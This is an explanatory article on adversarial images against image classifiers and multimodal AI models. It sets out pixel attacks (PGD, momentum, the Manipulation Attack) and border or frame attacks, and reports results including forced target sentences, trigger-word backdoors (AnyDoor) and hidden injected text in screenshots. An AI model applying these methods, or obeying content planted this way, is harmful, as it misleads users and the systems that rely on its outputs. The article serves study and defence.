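# Adversarial images made by pixel attacks and border attacks under fixed perturbation budgets

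## What is an adversarial image, and in what sense does it carry hidden content?

An adversarial image is a picture that looks ordinary to a person but makes an AI model produce an output of an attacker's choosing. The attacker starts from a normal picture, called the clean image, and computes changes to its colours that push the model towards that output. The changes may spread thinly over the whole picture or fill a narrow strip along its edge. Researchers have studied such images since 2013, at first on programs that sort photographs into categories. Since 2023 they have also made them for multimodal models, which are language models that accept both images and text. These include chatbots that answer questions about a photograph and software agents that work from screenshots.

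The common claim that an adversarial image contains a hidden instruction is misleading unless the reader knows what a model does with an image.

### From colour values to text

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on multimodal models, Vo (2026) writes the whole image as an array of height × width × colour channels, which is all the model receives.

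LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model from 2023, is far less capable than newer models, but it is a good example because its design is public and much of the research on adversarial images uses it or a close relative. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, describe how it processes a picture. The software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 small squares. *LLaVA-SP* (2025), which follows the same design, names an image encoder that takes input 336 pixels on a side and uses squares 14 pixels on a side, which gives 24 rows of 24. Each small square holds 588 colour values and the full image holds 338,688, all of which an attacker who controls the file can change.

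The encoder, a neural network called CLIP, turns each small square into a vector, a long list of numbers. It does not treat the squares in isolation: every square can influence the vector of every other. A much smaller network, the adapter, then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the adapter was a single matrix multiplication. What comes out is an image token, the vector by which the model represents one small square. (Many papers write "visual token".)

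Words take a shorter route, since the model looks up a stored vector for each word or word fragment. The two streams then merge. As *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) sets out, the system's instructions, the image tokens and the user's question pass through the layers of the language model as one sequence. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next text token, emits one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a complete answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

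P(answer | image, prompt) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | image, prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The model gets from the colour values to these probabilities by arithmetic, so someone who has the model can work out how a slight change to any colour value would raise or lower the probability of any given answer, and an attack exploits this. The sequence also has no barrier between what the user typed and what the picture contributed.

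Neo and colleagues point out that the image tokens an adapter produces mean nothing when decoded through the model's vocabulary, so the vector for a photograph of a car need not be close to the one for "car". The tokens are still tied to positions in the image. When Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of the 576 on average, with an uninformative average token, LLaVA-1.5 left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had previously mentioned it.

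### What the attacker changes, and to what end

The perturbation is the array of colour values left when the clean image is subtracted from the adversarial image. The target output is the text or label that the attacker wants. Some papers count an attack as successful whenever the output differs from the one for the clean input, as Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a particular one, so success rates under the two definitions are not comparable.

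In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, the open model PaliGemma 2 is shown a photograph of a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. It answers "stop" to the original photograph and "go" to a version perturbed to produce that target output. The same procedure with a different target yields "eject", which a traffic system's designer would not have listed as a possible answer. Attacks on older image classifiers could only push an image from one fixed category into another. With a multimodal model, the attacker can aim for any text the language model can generate, including a web address or a command to a software tool.

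Computing a perturbation normally requires a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) specify that the attacker must be able to calculate gradients of the model's output with respect to the image, which measure how each colour value affects the output. At the end, they round the colour values to whole numbers from 0 to 255 to fit the ordinary image format.

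A perturbation computed for one image and one question may fail when the question changes. A universal perturbation is made to work on many images or with many prompts. The attacker optimises it over a whole collection of images or prompts at once, hoping it will also work on cases outside the collection. It can be universal over prompts, meaning that the image produces its target output whatever the user asks, or universal over images, meaning that the same pattern works when added to any photograph.

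### Where the hidden content is

A user who zooms in on the altered traffic light may see a faint speckle, but will not find the word "go" written there at any scale.

The message might still be hidden in the image tokens. An attacker could try to shape a picture so that its tokens match the vectors of a written sentence, and the language model would then receive the sentence as if someone had typed it. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, considered this approach for two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and list it among those that did not work. They attribute the failure to the modality gap, which arises because the image encoder and the table of word vectors come from separate models that were not trained to produce similar vectors. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses the entire picture into a vector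 the size of one text token, which is too small to hold a sentence. Bailey and colleagues also found in informal tests that the approach failed. A few failed searches on small models cannot prove that no such picture exists. In the attacks that succeeded, researchers instead searched for colour values that make the target output probable, without constraining the image tokens.

So the "content" of an adversarial image is its effect on one or more models. This effect can be much like that of an instruction. Bailey and colleagues optimised an image so that LLaVA would respond as though the prompt had included a sentence saying that the Eiffel Tower was now in Rome. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber, although the sentence was in neither the picture nor the prompt.

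The effect depends on both the image and the model, so it can disappear when either changes. In tests by Bailey and colleagues, images that made LLaVA output a fixed sentence never did so on BLIP-2, a different open model. The effect can also depend on the question. In *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024) designed perturbations that are meant to leave answers unchanged unless the question includes a trigger word, which brings out the target output. Inspecting the file or asking the model a few harmless questions about the image would not expose the attack.

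People can find nothing legible in adversarial images, with one known exception. Bailey and colleagues also optimised square patches that had to work wherever they were placed in the image, and these patches came to contain recognisable objects and pieces of text that nobody had put there. The patches that worked covered at least half of the image, making them far more visible than a faint perturbation or a thin strip.

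### Other ways to hide content in a picture

Several other techniques hide content in images. We can distinguish them from adversarial images by asking whether a person with the right tool could read the content without running the target model.

An image with faint writing contains hidden content that a person can recover. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid commands from users of an AI browser by writing them in pale blue on yellow, which anyone can read by raising the contrast. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, this method works only if the model recognises the text and obeys it. LLaVA and PandaGPT did not comply when Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote prompts on pictures, and Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Agent Smith* that LLaVA-1.5 did not follow harmful instructions embedded in images either. Perturbations steered these same models,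 so a model that ignores writing in an image can still be vulnerable to an adversarial image.

Steganography, which hides a message inside other data, comes closer in appearance. A classic method stores the message in the last binary digit of each colour value. This changes each value by at most 1, so the picture looks untouched, as it may after a pixel attack. But the full message is in the image, and anybody who knows the scheme can extract it exactly without a neural network. There is no reason to expect a multimodal model to react to it.

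Image-scaling attacks exploit the resizing step. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) illustrates this with a picture of 4 by 4 pixels that software shrinks to 2 by 2. The simplest algorithm keeps four of the sixteen pixels and discards the rest, so an attacker can put one picture in those four and use the other twelve as camouflage. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces the weakness to scaling algorithms not processing all pixels equally. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) shows that the technique still works on several commercial assistants, using written commands that become legible only in the reduced copy. Trail of Bits advises developers to show users the picture that the model actually receives. This would expose the hidden words in a scaling attack, but a preview of an adversarial image would show the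 user the same harmless photograph.

### From ostriches to borders

The founding result is usually dated to 2014, although Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in the last days of the year before. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes a classifier f assign that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every colour value staying in its permitted range.

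Here ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Such perturbations made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label a series of photographs "ostrich" that it had previously recognised correctly. The differences had to be magnified ten times to be visible in print. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

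In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about one sixteenth as strong, computed for the classifier under attack, brought its accuracy to zero. The errors therefore depend far more on which values change, and in which direction, than on the total change, so the networks were not merely sensitive to noise. The paper called the altered inputs "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) added that much simpler linear classifiers share the weakness, so depth alone does not explain it.

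Multimodal models are also vulnerable to adversarial images. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, used perturbed images to make open models produce abusive text that their training discouraged. The best text-only attacks they tried had mostly failed against a language model with such training, partly because an attacker can only swap one text token for another, whereas colour values can be adjusted gradually. The paper also distinguishes a user who attacks a chatbot directly, and does not care what the picture looks like, from a third party who needs an honest user to pass the picture on and may care a great deal. Limits on the perturbation exist mainly for the second case. In July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered third-party attacks but set no limit on the perturbation. Bailey and colleagues tested a range of limits in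 September.

Two papers from February 2024, *Agent Smith* and the backdoor study by Lu and colleagues, whose method is called AnyDoor, each consider two kinds of limit on how an attacker may change an image. Four researchers, including Tianyu Pang of Sea AI Lab, co-wrote both papers, so the two are not fully independent. A pixel attack may change every pixel, but each colour value by no more than a small fixed amount, ε. A border attack may change colour values by any amount, but only within a strip of width h along the image's edge. The attacker fixes ε or h before computing the perturbation, and this limit is called the perturbation budget.

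The border attack does not fit well with older definitions based on small perturbations, because a border of coloured noise is small only in area. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as the product of a small perturbation, often one so slight that the original and altered pictures seem identical.

Most experiments with either attack use conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker knows the model's weights, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues defend by arguing that developers publish the weights of strong models and that the code of closed models may leak. The image also reaches the model without the recompression or resizing that a website might apply; Gu and colleagues test such alterations, but separately from their main simulations. The attacker usually doesn't know the user's question. Bagdasaryan and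 colleagues substitute a set of plausible questions, and Bailey and colleagues optimised against a training set of 52,000 instructions before testing on others. The attacker in NVIDIA's traffic-light example has an even easier task because the prompt never changes and is known in advance.

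## How does a pixel attack change a clean image?

A pixel attack changes an image in small steps. Each step moves every colour value slightly in the direction that makes the target output more probable. The budget ε keeps every value close to its original value.

To automate this, the attacker needs a loss, a number that falls as the model comes closer to producing the target output. With x for the clean image, δ for the perturbation and t for the target, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, state the problem in the form that most papers now use:

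minimise L(x + δ, t) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single colour value, up or down. The attacker fixes the size limit in advance and looks for the most effective perturbation within it, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a given label. Colour values here run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The second condition keeps the changed colour values between 0 and 1.

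In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the attacker can change all 150,528 colour values at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, which gives far too many images to try them all, so the attacker uses the gradient to search.

### One colour value, step by step

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. For a chosen target, one update is:

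xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ, t)) )

The attacker runs the model on the current image xₖ and computes the gradient ∇L, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each colour value rose. The sign function keeps only whether each of these numbers is positive or negative. Every colour value then moves by the same step α in the direction that lowers the loss. For an attacker who only wants to make the correct answer less likely, the formula has a plus sign here instead of a minus. Finally, the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

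The attack discards the size of the gradient because each colour value has its own limit. Leaving one value unchanged doesn't let another change more, so even a value with little influence should change as much as its limit allows. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, published in 2019, states formally that the signed step is the direction of steepest descent under this kind of limit.

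If a red value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If raising it lowers the loss and each step is 4, the attack moves it to 104, then to 108, then to 112, and projection returns it to 108. It stays at 108 as long as the gradient points the same way, but if changes in the rest of the image reverse the gradient, the next step takes it back to 104. The budget would let a value that starts at 250 reach 258, but the highest valid value is 255, so the attacker clips it to 255.

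The image file can hold only whole numbers. The original multi-step method, from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), avoided fractions by changing each value by exactly 1 per step. Later attacks often use fractional steps and round at the end, so 103.4 becomes 103. Rounding cannot push a change past a whole-number budget, but it can undo part of the attack's effect. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) add slight random noise while optimising so that the result does not depend on exact fractions. Zhang and colleagues point out that at a budget of 1/255, each value can only go down by one, stay the same or go up by one.

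PGD can start from the clean image or from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of tiny photographs. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses were nearly equal even though the perturbations differed widely. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better.

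A few steps are often enough to fool a classifier without defences. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) needed a median of three steps to make the classifier ResNet-50 mislabel a photograph at ε = 4/255. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so the typical photograph was mislabelled before any colour value reached its limit. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is a much easier goal than making a model produce a chosen sentence.

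### What momentum adds

PGD bases each step only on the current gradient, so it can zigzag or even loop. Doldo and colleagues describe cases where perturbations step outside the budget, projection returns them to an earlier point, and the same steps repeat forever.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

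gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attacker steps against the sign of g. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary method. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps a step with an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

Suppose that, for one colour value, the direction that lowers the loss is +3, −2, +3, −2 over four steps. Without momentum, signed steps move the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it began. With momentum μ = 0.9, the running total is 3, 0.7, 3.63 and about 1.27. The total stays positive, so the value rises at every step.

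How much momentum helps depends on the task. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the ordinary multi-step attack already fooled the classifier Inception v3 on every image, so momentum could not raise the success rate. It did raise the rate at which images made against Inception v3 also fooled another classifier, Inception v4, from 22.8% to 48.8%. Doldo and colleagues doubt the benefit against the model under attack, because they found that Auto-PGD, which combines momentum with adaptive step sizes, often did no better than fixed steps. They also note that the attack tends to get stuck in a loop when the budget contains no adversarial image, in which case escaping the loop achieves nothing. Both papers studied classifiers. Momentum has made more difference in forcing a multimodal model to output a whole sentence, which is a harder search.

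### Why tiny changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* explains how a change as small as 8 in 255 can turn one answer into another, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

Let the model multiply each colour value by a weight and add up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". There are n = 150,528 inputs, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants "cat" raises each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then pushes the score upwards:

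150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

Now let a coin toss decide whether each value goes up or down. The changes are exactly as large, but about half of them push the wrong way and almost everything cancels. The average shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

The aligned perturbation is about 388 times as effective as the random one. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "cat" against "dog", a model that is 99.99% sure of "dog" has a score of about −9.2. The aligned shift of 47 is more than enough to change the model's answer to "cat", while the random shift of 0.12 has almost no effect. Even at ε = 1/255, the aligned shift is 5.9, which is enough to change the answer of a model that is 99% sure of "dog". This is why a computed perturbation did much more damage to the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues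 than far stronger random noise.

The effect grows with the number of inputs, provided the weights stay the same size, while the largest change to any one value does not. (A border attack relies on the same sum, with fewer terms but larger ones.)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also tests the idea on a real linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every value by 0.25 in the direction given by the weights raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This budget is large, about 64 on the 255 scale, but the images are essentially black and white and people could still read them. They are also much smaller than photographs, so there are fewer changes to add up. The same paper reports that changing each colour value in a full photograph by one level changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network.

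### Where the linear picture fails

In the toy model, the gradient is the same for every image, so one signed step of size ε finds the best possible perturbation, and further steps can't improve it.

A deep network is roughly linear only close to the current image. As the colour values change, different parts of the network become active and the gradient changes, so the attacker has to keep recomputing it. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a single full-size step, they succeeded on 72.3% of images, compared with 100% when they took many small steps under the same budget.

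Mądry and colleagues found stronger evidence against a purely linear account. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient of the clean image, and perturbations matched that gradient less closely as the budget increased. They also found many separate solutions, typically at right angles to one another, whereas a linear model has only one best perturbation.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* warns that the linear calculation behind the figure of 47 overstates the damage to deep networks. It also overstates the damage to a linear classifier with many categories, because no single perturbation can line up with every category's weights at once. Even so, many small changes add up when they are coordinated, and random ones mostly cancel.

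### When the target is a sentence

For a classifier, the loss depends on the probability of one label. For a multimodal model, it depends on the probability of a whole sentence, and logarithms turn that product of token probabilities into a sum:

L = −[ log P(t₁ | image, prompt) + log P(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | image, prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁) ]

If a three-token target has probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the whole target has probability 0.04 and the loss is about 3.2. The second token accounts for most of the loss. Raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the target's to 0.36, so reducing the loss mostly means raising the probability of the tokens the model rates as unlikely. Some papers divide the loss by the number of tokens, which doesn't change a signed step.

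When computing this loss, the attacker supplies the correct earlier tokens of the target at every position, even if the model would have written something else. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Hijacking* that this shortcut, known as teacher forcing, avoids the heavy computation needed to get gradients through the model's own token-by-token generation. The drawback is that if the model gets an early token wrong when it writes for itself, it continues from a beginning that the attacker never optimised for.

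The loss also rewards only the chosen words in reply to the chosen prompt. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model. They took a photograph of one object, such as a dog, and optimised a perturbation so that the model would name another, such as a cat, when asked for the main object. They then asked the model further questions separately, and counted an attack as successful only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original one was. The success rate stayed near 24% from ε = 4/255 to 16/255. The larger budget didn't help because the loss didn't reward removing the original object.

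Zhang and colleagues got better results with a different loss, which made the image tokens of the dog photograph resemble, position by position, those of a real cat photograph. Success on the same strict test rose from 38% at 4/255 to 72% at 16/255. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had failed to make image tokens match the vectors of written words, but here both sets of tokens come from pictures, so the modality gap does not arise. However, the attacker needs a picture of whatever the model should recognize and cannot dictate a particular sentence.

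### How exactly an attacker can control the text

The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack is a 2025 attempt to control a model's output word for word. Wang, Wang and colleagues first tried PGD on LLaVA, but report in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* that it failed to produce exact sentences. They then made two changes.

They replaced signed steps with Adam, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. The first average acts as momentum and the second adjusts the step size for each value. They also removed the projection, which they blame for disrupting the search. In its place, each colour value depends on a free number z:

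colour value = lowest allowed + σ(z) × (highest allowed − lowest allowed)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the red value that started at 100 with a budget of 8, z = 0 gives 100, a large positive z gives almost 108, and no z gives more than 108. The optimiser can therefore change z freely without exceeding the budget.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. With neither change, the attack succeeded 71% of the time and took 104 iterations on average. The smooth function alone raised the success rate to 79% and reduced the average to 71 iterations, while momentum alone raised it to 88% and reduced the average to 45. With both, the attack succeeded 96% of the time and took 26 iterations on average.

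The main test combined five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences, giving 500 cases for each of four open models. The attack had full access to the models' weights. In one case, the photograph showed pasta boiling on a stove and the prompt asked for a caption. All four models replied, "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together." The average success rate was 94% on LLaVA and between 89% and 90% on Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL.

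These averages need some caution. The table that reports them gives no ε, although the paper uses 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The rows for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. It is also unclear how closely an answer had to match the target words to count as a success. In an earlier version that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) posted in May, GPT-4o judged whether the target had influenced the answer. The final version describes string matching as suitable for this task, but reports the same success rates.

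For other goals the paper does report results by budget, again with GPT-4o as the judge. The ranges below cover the four models.

| What the attacker wanted | No perturbation | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmless question | 0–1% | 88–97% | 94–100% | 98–100% |
| Denial that a visible object is there | 0–7% | 99–100% | 98–100% | 97–100% |
| Irrelevant answer about a painting | 0% | 78–90% | 87–98% | 93–99% |
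| Caption in place of a category | 24–81% | 85–98% | 95–99% | 98–99% |

The column for unperturbed images matters most in the last row, where the judge counted Phi-3 as hijacked in 81% of cases, since a model's normal reply to a request for a category can already read like a caption. The first two rows give much clearer evidence of the attack's effect. In both, a budget of 4/255 works nearly as well as 16/255, but the target is a refusal or a "no", which is a short and common reply, and Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer targets are harder to force.

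In 2023, Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA output a fixed string, with 94% success at a perturbation budget of 4/255 according to Zhang and colleagues. The paper's claim to be the first to control every output token precisely is therefore hard to accept. The newer attack adds a wider range of models and target sentences.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, a separate team, have since confirmed the central result. They ran the Manipulation Attack on LLaVA-1.5, InternVL-2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. When they asked the question used in the optimisation, the attack produced the target response in 99%, 94% and 86% of cases respectively. PGD succeeded in 69%, 93% and 27% of cases, so it is more effective than the original paper suggests, but much less reliable than the Manipulation Attack. When they asked questions unrelated to the image, the Manipulation Attack's success rate fell to 9% on LLaVA-1.5 and below 1%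 on the other two models.

### One perturbation for many prompts or images

An attacker who cannot predict the question needs a universal perturbation. The usual construction keeps the same δ and averages the loss over K pairs of images and prompts:

minimise (1/K) × [ L(x₁ + δ, prompt₁, t) + … + L(x_K + δ, prompt_K, t) ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Averaging the gradient over image-prompt pairs would be unnecessary in the linear toy model, where the best perturbation depends only on the weights and so works equally well on every image. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the image and the prompt. Averaging strengthens the changes that help on most pairs and cancels those that help on one pair but hurt on another. An attacker who needs only one picture keeps the image fixed and varies the prompts.

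The idea comes from work on classifiers, where *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern could make a network mislabel most natural photographs. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the procedure made several passes through a collection of images. For each image, it adjusted the shared pattern until the network was fooled, then projected the pattern back into the budget.

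Lu and colleagues averaged over 40 or 80 pairs and tested on 200 others. Going from 40 to 80 pairs improved the pixel attack in five of six comparisons. Their trigger-word attack adds two equally weighted losses, one for questions with the trigger and one for questions without it. Lu and colleagues' default budget was 32/255, eight times the 4/255 at which the Manipulation Attack forced refusals for known questions. The models and tasks differ, but it makes sense that a pattern that must work in many cases needs a larger budget.

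Besides averaging, an attack can cope with new questions by keeping the model's attention on the image. As a multimodal model writes each token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight that sets how much that token contributes. Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed that the answer drew mainly on the image tokens when an adversarial image kept working under a new question, but not when it failed. They added a penalty to the loss whenever attention to the image fell below a set multiple of attention to the text. On unrelated questions, their images then produced the target in 67% of cases on LLaVA-1.5, 96% on InternVL-2.5 and 66% on Qwen2.5-VL. This is good evidence that the Manipulation Attack's weakness comes from its loss, and that an attacker can have exact control without knowing the question.

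Other attempts at universal attacks have changed models' answers without controlling their content. Liu and Lao picked one of 60 prompts at random for each step, which amounts to averaging over all of them. At ε = 16/255, the perturbation altered 66% of 6,615 answers from four open models, but only two answers contained the target phrase word for word. One of the models, BLIP-2, showed no change, and Liu and Lao could not determine why. However, they computed a separate adversarial image first instead of optimising directly on the photographs, then used a pre-trained network to convert it into a faint pattern for any photograph. They say this conversion erases part of the message.

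## How can a thin border change what a model says about the whole image?

A border attack leaves the middle of an image intact but can still change the model's answer, because a neural network combines information from every part of the image before it responds. Strong enough signals from the edge can outweigh those from the subject. Researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2018, years before trying it on multimodal models.

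### One frame for every photograph

Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, imagined someone uploading forbidden videos to a sharing site. The uploader wants the site's automatic filter to misclassify the video but wants viewers to see all of it without distraction. Changing every pixel degrades the video and a patch hides part of it, so the researchers put a frame a few pixels wide around the picture. They trained one frame to work on every image.

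Training starts from a frame of random colours. The attacker puts the current frame around each photograph in a small batch, runs the classifier and computes how each colour value in the frame affects the probability of the correct labels. The attacker then adjusts the frame to lower those probabilities and moves on to the next batch. The photographs and the classifier never change. For N photographs x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N, the goal is to find the frame θ that solves:

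minimise (1/N) × [ log P(y₁ | x₁ framed by θ) + … + log P(y_N | x_N framed by θ) ]

The frame's colours can take any valid value, and an S-shaped function like the σ in the Manipulation Attack keeps them in that range. After five passes over the training photographs, the attacker can paste the finished frame around any new picture with no further changes.

The main test used ResNet-50 on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A frame one pixel wide around a 224-by-224-pixel photograph has 900 pixels, less than 2% of the framed image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, which was 76.13% without a frame.

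| Type of frame | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.99% | 72.90% | 72.39% | 72.34% |
| Random colours | 70.13% | 67.63% | 68.36% | 67.25% |
| Trained | 10.53% | 0.44% | 0.11% | 0.10% |

Random colours in the frame lower the classifier's accuracy by at most nine percentage points, so most of the damage comes from the trained pattern. A classifier that gave every photograph the same label would have an accuracy of 0.1%. The attacked classifier came close to doing this, labelling most of the framed photographs "maypole", and it usually did so again when Żołna and colleagues retrained the frame from scratch. They guess that a maypole's many colours make it easy for a frame to imitate.

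To test whether the attack needed such a convenient label, they also trained frames for eight randomly chosen target labels. Frames of width 4 made the model output the target label for 99.66% of photographs on average, and for 99.15% with the hardest label.

The method also worked on video. The classifier sorts 16-frame clips into 101 kinds of action, and the attacker puts the same border around every frame. Accuracy fell from 85.95% to 65.77% at width 1, 22.12% at width 2 and 2.05% at width 4, while borders of random colours never lowered it below 79%. A border of a given width was less effective than on ImageNet, even though it covered a larger share of each frame, which was only 112 pixels on a side.

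Żołna and colleagues then used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a label. The map highlighted the object in ordinary photographs and the edges in framed ones. They show only a few examples and give no measurement, but the result fits the design of ResNet-50. The model averages its features over all positions in the image before it scores the labels, so strong features along the edge can outweigh those of the object.

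### Outside the picture or on top of it

The 2018 frame lay outside the photograph, so a frame 4 pixels wide turned a 224-pixel image into a 232-pixel one. ResNet-50 accepts images of different sizes, but the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 does not. An attacker who wants a border on a fixed-size image must either shrink the photograph to fit inside a frame or overwrite its outer pixels. Gu and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both overwrote the outer pixels in their 2024 border attacks. Gu and colleagues credit the framing paper for the idea of a border attack. Żołna and colleagues had already tried overwriting on ResNet-50, where a strip 4 pixels wide reduced accuracy to 0.12%.

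Overwriting the edge of a 336-pixel image with a border 6 pixels wide destroys 7% of the picture. That area is usually background in a photograph, but in a screenshot it could include a menu or an address bar. Shrinking the image to fit inside the border keeps the whole scene at a slightly lower resolution.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Phi* why either kind of border suits a universal attack. Adding the same pixel perturbation to a new photograph may push some colour values outside the valid range, and clipping them changes the perturbation. A border has the same colours on every photograph, so the model receives exactly the strip that the attacker trained. Lu and colleagues also put one border on randomly selected stills from a video, and it kept working as the scene changed.

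### The same search behind a mask

The border attack of Gu and colleagues uses the same search as their pixel attack, including the gradient steps with momentum. The difference is a mask M, an array the size of the image that contains 1 for every colour value in the strip and 0 everywhere else. With ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the problem becomes:

minimise L(x + M ⊙ δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ x + M ⊙ δ ≤ 1

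The limit ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε does not apply to a border attack, so the attacker may give the border pixels any colour. In a 5 by 5 pixel image with a border of width 1, the mask has ones at the 16 outer pixels, which the attacker may change, and zeros at the 9 inner pixels.

The mask enters the search where the attacker adds the new gradient to the running total:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + M ⊙ ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

Multiplying by M sets the gradient to zero outside the strip. The running total and the signed step therefore stay at zero there, and the inner pixels never change. Inside the strip, a red value that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 0 to 255, but large changes take many steps. Gu and colleagues moved each value by half a level per step, so a value of 100 needs 310 steps in the same direction to reach 255, while a pixel attack can reach its budget of 8 in 16 steps.

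The gradient still depends on the whole image, because the attacker runs the model on the full picture and computes the loss from its output. The attacker therefore searches for border colours that produce the target output when combined with the photograph, whether the photograph pushes the model towards that output or away from it.

An attack can also combine both kinds of limit. Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026), in *SteeringFrames*, shrink the photograph and surround it with what looks like an ordinary picture frame. They then train the frame's colours, keeping each within 32/255 of its starting value.

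### How the edge can influence the rest

The linear toy model of the previous section already shows that position alone gives no protection. A 6-pixel strip around a 224-pixel image contains 15,696 colour values. If each starts at mid-grey and the attacker makes it black or white, whichever raises the score, the total shift is:

15,696 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 78

If a model gives "dog" a probability of 99.99%, shifting the log-odds by only about 9.2 is enough to change its answer. The toy model adds up all its inputs, so a value at the edge counts as much as one in the centre.

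In multimodal models, the border's influence passes through two transformers, one in the image encoder and one in the language model. Suppose the encoder cuts a 224-pixel image into squares 14 pixels on a side. This gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 image tokens. A 6-pixel border touches only the 60 squares in the outermost ring, covering 67% of each corner square and 43% of each of the others. On LLaVA-1.5's 336-pixel input, the same border touches 92 of 576 squares.

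At the start, then, the vectors for the other 196 squares are identical to those of the clean image. They change at the first attention layer, where every token collects information from all the others. Each token compares itself with every token j, which gives a score sⱼ, and the scores determine how much each token contributes:

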